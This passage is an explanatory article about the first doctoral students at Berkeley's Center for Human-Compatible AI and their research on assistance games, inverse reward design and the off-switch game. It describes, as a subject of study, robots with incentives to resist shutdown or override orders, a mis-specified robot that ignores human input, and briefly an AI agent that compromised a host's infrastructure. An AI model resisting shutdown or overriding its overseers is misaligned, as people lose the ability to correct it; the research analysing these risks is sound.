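# The first PhD students of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and their theses, 2016 to 2022

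## The Berkeley center and its first doctoral students

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He wanted AI researchers to build machines that try to help people while remaining unsure what people want, instead of machines that pursue a goal somebody has written down. Doctoral students did much of the early work, among them Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Rohin Shah, Smitha Milli, Adam Gleave, Daniel Filan and Lawrence Chan. Five of these six wrote dissertations, which together cover how a machine could learn its goal from people, how trained systems fail, and what happens inside them. Chan published on related problems but appears not to have filed a dissertation.

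### Founding and funding

CHAI's launch announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, is dated August 29, 2016. Russell's partners at Berkeley were the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern joined from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from Michigan.

The center depended heavily on one funder, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) reports a recommended grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell expected he could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and eventually around $7 million a year, so the grant was enough to start the center but fell well short of funding the full plan. Russell already had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life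 Institute, $280,000 from the US defense research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that money was committed to other uses, and Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new funding.

Open Philanthropy funded the center mostly to help build the field of AI safety. It thought a well-funded center at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps move their careers into it, and would help establish AI safety as a normal part of machine learning. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. But it was far from certain the center would succeed. It estimated a 50% chance that, after two years, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good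 reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

Later funding included a $200,000 supplement for research by graduate students and postdocs, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, and a five-year renewal of $11,955,246, listed in its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The renewal provided a little over twice as much per year as the founding grant. By September 2020 CHAI had roughly 25 PhD students.

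### A fixed objective or an uncertain one

Russell calls the usual way of designing an AI system the "standard model". A designer writes down an objective and treats it as complete and correct, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that scores highest. At the launch, Russell gave the example of a household robot that is ordered to clean the bath and wipes it with somebody's white dress, because the order includes nothing about the value of a clean dress. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) gives the example of social media systems, already in use, that choose what people see in order to maximize "engagement". Russell holds that these systems have pushed users toward extremes, though the size of that effect is still an empirical question.

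*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) distinguishes this kind of failure, which better engineering does not remove, from ordinary malfunction. A driver-assistance system that crashes because it misreads the road should improve with better computer vision. A recommender that promotes addictive posts already does well at its stated objective, and a more capable version would further exploit the gap between engagement and what people value.

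Russell proposes instead that the machine's objective be to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine starts out uncertain what they prefer and treats their behavior as evidence. Russell argues that such a machine has reason to act cautiously and to let people switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that its plan may be bad. The mathematical form of this idea is the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows.

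Russell also describes the new model as strictly more general than the old one. The old model is the special case in which the machine is certain of its objective. Russell acknowledges that a machine that becomes certain of the wrong objective can resist shutdown. The approach therefore depends heavily on how the machine infers what people want from what they do, and most of the center's early technical work concerned that step.

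### Rewards, policies and imperfect choosers

A reward function scores each situation or action, and a designer builds an AI system to maximize the total score. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, notes that these scores add up over time, which suits a robot or a self-driving car that has to act repeatedly. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

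A robot that fetches coffee might receive a reward of 10 for delivering the cup and −1 for every step. A four-step route earns 6 and a seven-step route earns 3, so the best policy is to take the short route. That remains the best policy even if the short route crosses a freshly mopped floor, because the reward function doesn't penalize dirty tracks.

Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from behavior to reward. Suppose a person fetching the coffee takes the seven-step route. If that person chooses perfectly and values the delivery at 10 and each step at −1, then the penalty for tracks on the clean floor must be at least 3. With a smaller penalty, the short route would have scored higher. The idea was older than CHAI. Andrew Ng and Russell published on it in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng in 2004. It was attractive in 2016 because nobody has to write the penalty for dirty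 floors into the machine.

Behavior alone rarely reveals which reward function a person is following. A reward of zero for everything trivially fits whatever the person does, because it makes every route equally good. Doubling every reward also leaves a perfect chooser's decisions unchanged. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, starts from the fact that many different reward functions specify the same objective.

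The other difficulty is that people make mistakes. Researchers usually handle this by modeling a person as noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational": someone who chooses better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that grows exponentially with reward. In symbols,

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward),

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. To get actual probabilities, divide each option's exponential by the sum over all the options.

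With β = 1 and two options worth 2 and 1, the exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72. The person chooses the better option with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. That probability is 50% at β = 0 and about 95% at β = 3, and it approaches 100% as β grows without limit. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so options worth 102 and 101 would also give 73% at β = 1.

A machine can learn a person's preferences by applying the formula in reverse. Suppose it considers the person equally likely to value tea at 2 and coffee at 1, or the other way round. With β = 1, seeing the person choose tea once raises the probability that they prefer tea from 50% to 73%. Three choices of tea in a row raise it to about 95%. If the person then picks coffee, the probability drops to about 88% and the machine can keep learning. A model that assumed perfect choices would have ruled out both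 hypotheses by this point, because a tea lover would never pick coffee and a coffee lover would never pick tea.

Doubling β has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every reward, so a machine cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. The model also treats errors as random slips that become rarer as the stakes rise. But people who give in to temptation err in a consistent direction, so a machine using this formula may mistake the temptation for a preference. Milli devotes a chapter to that problem.

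### The six students and their dates

The remaining two dissertations have different subjects. Shah (2020), in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that a place where people have been acting already contains evidence of what they want. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, asks whether the neurons of a trained network fall into groups that a researcher could study separately. The table lists all six students' dates and supervision. Most of the years at Berkeley come from the alumni entries in CHAI's *Our People*.

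| Student | Years at Berkeley | Dissertation chairs or advisers | Dissertation | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan (co-chairs) | *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* | Summer 2021 |
| Shah | 2014–2020 | Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell (advisers) | *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* | 2020 |
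| Milli | 2017–2022 | Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt (co-chairs) | *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* | Summer 2022 |
| Gleave | 2017–2022 | Stuart Russell (chair) | *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* | Fall 2022 |
| Filan | Start year not listed; to 2024 | Stuart Russell (chair) | *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* | Spring 2024 |
| Chan | Start year not listed | Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell (advisers) | None found | None found |

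Russell chaired or advised five of the six students and sat on Milli's committee. Dragan chaired or advised four and sat on Gleave's. The sources disagree slightly about dates. CHAI has Gleave at Berkeley until 2023, but Gleave's CV ends the PhD in 2022. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation is dated after the last year CHAI lists for Hadfield-Menell.

The dates 2016 to 2022 describe the group only roughly. They run from the opening of the center to the semester in which Gleave filed. Hadfield-Menell had begun the PhD three years before CHAI existed, and Shah two years before. Shah first worked in programming languages, on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs), and joined CHAI in the fall of 2017, in the fourth year of the PhD. Milli was still an undergraduate at Berkeley in 2016. Milli and Gleave both began the PhD in 2017. Filan did not file until 2024.

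It is less clear whether Chan finished the PhD. An undated profile from the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes Chan as a fifth-year PhD candidate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, writes in its profile that Chan "was also a PhD student" at Berkeley. Chan's profile on the forum LessWrong, under the name LawrenceC, lists Berkeley among previous affiliations. In 2026, Chan described being "on leave" from the PhD. The University of California's online archive, eScholarship, holds the other five students' dissertations but appears to have none by Chan. Together, this evidence suggests that Chan has not finished the degree, rather than that the archive is missing a dissertation.

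Open Philanthropy hoped that a center would draw people into AI safety, and Milli is the clearest example among the students. Milli traces the dissertation's theme to Russell's pointing out in 2016 how misguided the standard model was. Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI that spring, before the center launched, and Russell lists Milli among the students it helped to interest in the center's work. Gleave spent a year as a quantitative trader and credits Beth Barnes with the push to take AI safety seriously as a career, while Filan credits the LessWrong community's discussions of the dangers of advanced AI. CHAI gave these two an adviser, colleagues and time. Gleave spent most of the first year reading and arguing about research agendas, worried at the time that this was a waste, and later thanked Russell for the freedom.

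### The wider cohort

CHAI also lists the later posts of several other students who belonged to the center in the same years. Jaime Fisac became an assistant professor at Princeton, Michael Dennis a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Thanard Kurutach a research scientist at the self-driving car company Cruise. Vael Gates went to Stanford as a postdoc and later became head of community at FAR.AI. Thomas Krendl Gilbert took a postdoc at Cornell Tech and then became chief executive of Hortus AI. Dan Hendrycks became director of the Center for AI Safety.

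CHAI membership was loosely defined, so any count of "CHAI PhDs" depends on who is counting. Hendrycks's 2022 dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, was chaired by Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, neither of whom was a founding investigator of the center. According to the center's own *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), six students completed PhDs between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 and took positions at DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State University and Cruise. Five of those destinations match Shah, Hadfield-Menell, Gilbert, Gates and Kurutach. The Oregon State post went to Karthika Mohan, whom CHAI elsewhere describes as a postdoctoral scholar and who had earned a PhD at UCLA before coming to Berkeley.

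## Machines uncertain of their goal: Hadfield-Menell and Chan

Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose incentives differ from the principal's. Hadfield-Menell treats the person an AI system works for as the principal and the system as the agent. He argues that designers create a conflict of goals whenever they give a system incomplete or incorrect incentives, and that they can reduce this conflict by building systems that respond to uncertainty about the real goal. He also argues that an assistance game is the right model of the problem, because it allows for a person who deliberately teaches the machine.

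### How a proxy objective helps and then harms

A proxy objective is the goal written into a system, which may leave out part of what its designers want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimizing a proxy becomes counterproductive. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot's proxy rewards only some of these attributes.

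The pattern appears with just two attributes. Suppose a coffee robot splits its budget between flavor (a) and buying from farms that don't damage the environment (b), with a + b = 10. The person's true utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, but the proxy rewards only a. Under the true utility, each extra unit of either attribute is worth less than the one before.

| Flavor, a (rewarded) | Environment, b (left out) | True utility |
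|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The robot helps the person at first, because flavor was scarce. Past (5, 5), each unit it moves lowers the person's utility, which falls without limit as b approaches zero. The proxy score rises throughout, so nobody watching that score would notice that utility had started to fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If those minimums are low enough, the person's utility ends up below any given level. The theorem's one condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or bad. Roughly speaking, diminishing returns and shared resources guarantee this. In the paper's example, a content recommender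 has to balance ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and it eventually does harm whichever two of these the designers put in the proxy.

The outcome depends heavily on the floor, though. If a law kept b from falling below 3, the coffee robot would stop at (7, 3), where utility is 3.04, still better than at the start. The theorem applies to a fixed proxy that a system pursues without limit, in a world where nothing outside the system protects what the proxy omits, so it doesn't predict that every incomplete objective ends in disaster.

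One theoretical remedy is for designers to make the robot leave the unrewarded attributes as it found them, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but the robot would then have to protect things nobody has listed. The other is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals, always rewarding the attributes where an extra unit of resources does the most good. At (2, 8) the person would reward flavor, and at (5, 5) they would stop. Revising the proxy works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot may waste resources, the person can guarantee no better than zero gain, which they get by switching it off immediately.

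### The off-switch game

Switching a system off works only if the system allows it. A robot with a fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason not to allow it, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a robot would have an incentive to leave its switch alone.

The robot has a plan whose value to the person, U, may be negative. Only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

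Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. If the robot waits, a rational person lets the plan go ahead only when U is positive, so waiting yields U in that case and 0 otherwise, an average of E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, waiting is never worse on average than acting or switching off.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the plan when it is bad. If the robot were 99% sure that the plan was good, acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. At full certainty, waiting has no advantage. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone only if it is unsure about U and the person's decision carries information about U, so it would have no reason to wait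 if lightning tripped the switch at random.

People make mistakes, which weakens the case for deferring. If the person makes the right call with probability q, waiting in the 60/40 example is worth 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4, which beats acting only if q is above 60%. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should wait only for someone who is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain what an irrational person wants.

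Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the 2016 analysis, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of options.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), with Milli as lead author, argues against blind obedience on the grounds that people make mistakes. A robot that follows every order can never do better than the person giving them, but one that infers the person's preferences from many orders can correct an occasional mistake. Hadfield-Menell proves that always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs.

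That argument assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. Someone might usually order rich coffee drinks but sometimes pick a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. A robot whose model leaves out the budget will treat the lighter orders as mistakes and "correct" them. In the dissertation's simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features were still overriding good orders after 100 rounds, and people would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had superfluous features obeyed too often for a while and then recovered. If designers have to err, they should include too many features in the robot's model of the person rather than too few.

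Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a wrong model can remove the incentive to obey. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The robot is given these odds, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes it to assign +54 to the −50 outcome. A robot with this error ranks the risky action higher in either case, so no information from the person can change its choice. The −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the person could gain at best.

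Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects more from carrying on. Hard-coding the robot to shut down on command does help, and lets the person get an average of 0.9. But if the robot can bypass the switch, the problem returns. Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that engineers have verified. This seems right, because the off-switch theorem shows that a robot will defer if it already has the correct kind of doubt, and a robot with a bug may not have it.

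Carey and Everitt (2023) later made the required assumptions more explicit. In *Human Control*, they proved that a machine playing an assistance game is "shutdown aligned" under several conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed.

The 2016 game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely:

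| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

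Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication can, counterintuitively, make the assistant defer less. This is a serious problem for the original result, because people worry about shutdown mostly with systems that know far more than they do.

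### Reading a proxy as evidence

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is uncertain about its goal. Hadfield-Menell proposed inverse reward design as a possible source of that uncertainty. The robot treats the objective its designer wrote as evidence about the real goal, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behavior in that environment, so any two reward functions that lead to similar behavior there remain about equally plausible.

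The coffee robot's designer might have tested it only with legal suppliers. A robot that took the proxy literally would favor black-market beans because they cut costs. Under inverse reward design, the robot would be highly uncertain about those beans, because the tests provide no evidence for or against them, and a cautious planner would stay with legal suppliers. Hadfield-Menell also let designers supply a series of proxies, one for each new environment. In a study with human participants, this method reduced the effort of designing rewards and worked well in unfamiliar situations.

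### The assistance game and the reason to teach

So far the person has only given orders, written objectives or pressed a switch, but in an assistance game the person is a full player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which is usually called CIRL. Alan Fern and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2014, but without treating the person as a strategic player.

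The game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule giving the probability of the next state after both players have acted;
- a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a goal θ (theta);
- a probability distribution from which the starting state and θ are drawn, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

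Both players receive the same reward, but only the person sees θ.

This gives the person a reason to teach the robot or, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) puts it, an incentive to behave informatively so that the robot becomes more helpful. Suppose that setting up the coffee robot's preferences takes five minutes of effort, worth −5, and makes every later cup better by 1. Ignoring the discount, the setup is worthwhile for somebody who expects to use the robot for more than five mornings, but not for somebody thinking only about today's coffee. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this incentive because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. The CIRL paper proved that such behavior is in general suboptimal.

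The solution is a pair of policies, one for teaching and one for learning. The original paper reduced the task of finding them to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world. General POMDPs quickly become intractable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) provided a faster algorithm and tested it on a cooking task in which the robot had to work out the recipe. Pairs that taught and learned did better than pairs using standard inverse reinforcement learning, but the problems were still tiny.

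For years, most studies of assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used more than 10^400 in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both receive +1 for every correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for every incorrect one.

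PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with extra help from the researchers, it built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts both the finished house and the person's next move, and a search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. This assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

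The researchers also needed a realistic simulated person to train against, so they recorded 18 building sessions with five people. Simulated builders that only maximized reward predicted real behavior badly, and ones that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. Simulated builders that combined imitation with planning worked best.

They used that model of the person to compare AssistanceZero with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert, much as companies fine-tune chatbots on example answers. The simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They particularly liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one misplaced block, it often removed others like it.

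This is good evidence that the computational obstacle is smaller than it looked, but weaker evidence about the safety argument, because the person has an exact blueprint in mind and nobody in the experiment needs to switch the assistant off. Laidlaw and colleagues also made no comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings, because it doesn't fit the building task easily. They sketched how to train a language model through an assistance game but did not try it.

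### Chan on people who are still learning, and people who are biased

The standard assistance game assumes that the person knows what they want. Chan and Hadfield-Menell, with colleagues, studied a person who is still finding out, and that work became part of chapter 6 of Hadfield-Menell's dissertation. They used a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which each "arm" pays off at an unknown average rate and a player must try several to find the best. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, the robot decides which one to pull, and the person sees what it pays. The robot sees only the requests.

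A robot that assumes the person already knows the best option will mistake experiments for preferences. For example, if someone orders an espresso on Monday just to try it, the robot may serve them espresso all week. The robot can instead make sure the person explores the options enough, which works for many kinds of people.

The pair can do better still if the person's requests encode the rewards. If each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, the person can ask for the same arm again after a 1 and for a random arm after a 0, a strategy known as win-stay-lose-shift. The robot can then reconstruct every reward, and the pair can learn as fast as the best single player who sees everything. But if the two haven't agreed on a code and the person uses the opposite one, staying after a loss and shifting after a win, the robot may end up seeking out the worst arm. This risk is smaller when the person's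 actions also affect the outcome directly. In the dissertation's cooking task, a robot that expected a teacher still did well with a person who simply cooked, because good teaching there looked much like good cooking.

In 2021 Chan examined what a machine can learn from people who err systematically. Chan simulated such people by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, so that they planned badly in particular ways. A machine that treated them as noisily rational, with random errors, did much worse than one that modeled their biases correctly, and sometimes did worse than if it had kept its initial beliefs.

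The more surprising finding was that a machine can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, someone can have a reward worth 3 today or a different one next week, and the machine knows only that the later reward is worth between 4 and 10 to them. A patient person always waits, so the machine learns nothing from the choice. A person who halves the value of anything delayed waits only if the later reward is worth more than 6, so the machine learns which side of 6 the value lies on. To make this inference, the machine has to know the person's bias. Shah tried to learn such biases from data.

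### After Berkeley

Hadfield-Menell joined the faculty at MIT and started the Algorithmic Alignment Group there.

Chan moved away from the theory of assistance. At Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, Chan worked on causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a neural network works. Chan then joined ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and left in 2023 to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. One of Chan's projects used an understanding of how a network works to prove guarantees about its performance. Chan also organized a workshop at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning that was so crowded that fire rules kept people out.

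Chan rejoined METR in August 2024 and later called leaving a mistake, having underestimated METR's resources and how much there was to do there. After returning, Chan worked on measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. By November 2026, Chan's LessWrong profile, LawrenceC, listed a new employer, California's emergency-management agency, Cal OES. The first post on the profile links to OpenAI's account of a security incident in which an AI agent compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

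## Evidence of what people want: Shah and Milli

Hadfield-Menell's robots learn from what people order, write or demonstrate. Shah's dissertation adds another source, the state of the world when the robot arrives, which takes no extra effort for people to provide. People have usually lived in a place for some time and arranged it to suit themselves, so an intact vase beside a busy path suggests that somebody has been walking around it. Shah argues that this evidence is particularly useful for learning what a robot should leave alone, which is also what people are most likely to forget to mention.

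### Simulating the past

Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in Alice's living room and considers it equally likely that she cares about vases or doesn't. Suppose also that people who care leave a vase intact 90% of the time, and people who don't care do so 50% of the time. The probability that Alice cares is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. If she has lived there so long that someone who doesn't care would have kept the vase intact only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%. But if the vase stands in a corner where nobody walks, both kinds of people nearly always leave it intact, and the robot learns almost nothing about whether Alice cares.

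Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It works as follows:

1. Suppose a reward function, in the form of a weight for each feature of the world, such as the number of broken vases.
2. Work out how a noisily rational person with those weights would act in every situation.
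3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that would end in the observed state.
4. Adjust the weights to make that total larger, and repeat.

In symbols, the algorithm looks for the weights θ that maximize

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ),

where s₀ is the observed state and the sum covers every history that ends there. If the robot knew the true history, step 4 would be ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Since it doesn't, RLSP averages the adjustments over all the possible histories, giving the more probable ones more weight.

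Dust on the vase has little effect on the weights, because dust settles regardless of what Alice wants. But the robot has to know this. If it thought vases stayed clean by themselves, it might conclude that Alice had made hers dusty on purpose.

A robot that maximized only the inferred reward would mostly do nothing, because by assumption the world is already close to how Alice likes it. Shah calls this a "status quo bias". The researchers therefore added the inferred reward to the one the designer had specified, and used a tunable number to balance the two.

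They tested the result in small grid worlds against three other robots. One followed the specified reward alone, another was also penalized for any change to the features of the starting state, and the last was penalized for making states of the world harder to reach.

| Task | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
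| Do the same with a toy train running | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples with no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train powered when the reward mentions only the door | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Spare a vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for change immediately broke the toy train, because that kept it in the same place. In the battery task, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred from this that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the other battery. Using up the battery counted as damage under both penalties.

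RLSP broke the distant vase because Alice would never have come near it on her way to her goal. It spared the vase when the researchers didn't give it her starting position, since its calculation then included histories in which her shortest route ran through the vase.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If the assumed time is too long, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she wants things done, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much.

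These worlds had known rules and hand-picked features, and one person had shaped each. In a real home, several people with different wishes shape the state together, and a room may be messy only because its owner is busy. The method also misses preferences that people have never had to act on. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there.

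### The deep-learning version

Outside a grid world, nobody can list every possible history. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, trained neural networks to run the simulation backward. One network predicts which action came just before a given state, and another predicts the state before that action. From the start of this simulated past, the algorithm then simulates forward using its current estimate of the reward function. If the backward run contains an intact vase and the forward run a broken one, the algorithm raises the reward for intact vases. It stops adjusting when the two runs match.

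The researchers tested this on simulated bodies in a physics engine. A policy trained on the true reward stood in for the person, and the algorithm received 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of the policy's behavior. In a separate test of more unusual skills, the algorithm learned fairly well from a single snapshot how to balance a cheetah-like robot on its front leg, although the robot sometimes fell on its back. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

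A much simpler method, which ignored the past and rewarded the robot for resembling the snapshot, sometimes did better. With one snapshot of the cheetah running backward, it scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for the full algorithm and 13,361 for the policy that supplied the snapshot. On balancing a pendulum, the full algorithm scored 303 out of 1,000 and the simple method scored 6. Even 303 is a poor score, and the researchers had added recordings of an expert balancing the pendulum to the training data. The benefit of simulating the past therefore depends heavily on the task. Lindner and colleagues also found the backward networks hard to train, and they simulated at most ten past steps in the balancing test because errors accumulated.

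These experiments also simulated a person who was easy to learn from. The method used to train the stand-in policy produces roughly the noisily rational behavior that the algorithm assumes, whereas real people make systematic mistakes.

### Learning people's biases from data

In his first research project at CHAI, Shah had already tried to deal with people's systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine should not conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep over missed deadlines. Since nobody can list every human bias, Shah and his colleagues tried to learn the biases from behavior. They treated behavior as the result of a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into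 actions, and used a neural network as the planner.

Behavior alone can't reveal both a person's goals and how they plan. Someone who plans perfectly toward a goal acts exactly like someone who plans as badly as possible toward the opposite goal. The researchers tried two extra assumptions. In the first, the machine was given the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and could learn the planner from those. In the second, it was given no rewards but started with a nearly perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the behavior.

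The demonstrators were simulated people on a 14 × 14 grid. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged their chances of success, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

| What the machine assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People are noisily rational | 80% |
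| Learned planner, some rewards known | 90% |
| Learned planner, starting near perfect | 86% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 3% |

Learning the biases helped, but all five versions used the same kind of neural network, which did not plan very well. When the demonstrator was flawless, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, and the networks that learned the planner scored about 87%. For simulated people who naively gave in to temptation, an exact planner that ignored the bias scored 96%, while the learned planner scored 91% with some rewards known. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. That conclusion seems a little harsh, because the exact planner averaged only 72% across all the simulated people, including those who also made random errors.

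Chan's later study found that a machine can benefit greatly from knowing a person's biases. Shah's experiment shows that this knowledge is hard to get from data, even in a toy world. In December 2020, Shah told Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he had largely come around to the noisily rational model because it had the features he thought mattered most.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

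Milli kept the noisily rational model and asked how many kinds of human behavior it could cover. Her answer, developed with Hong Jun Jeon and Dragan, is "reward-rational choice", which treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The person may never have seen the options listed. A "grounding" function, written ψ (psi), maps each option to something the robot could do, because a reward function can score a robot's behavior but not a word or the press of a button. The probability that the person picks option c from the set C is

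P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The simplest case is a comparison. The robot shows someone routes A and B and asks which is better. The options are the two routes, and each maps to itself:

P(A) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))].

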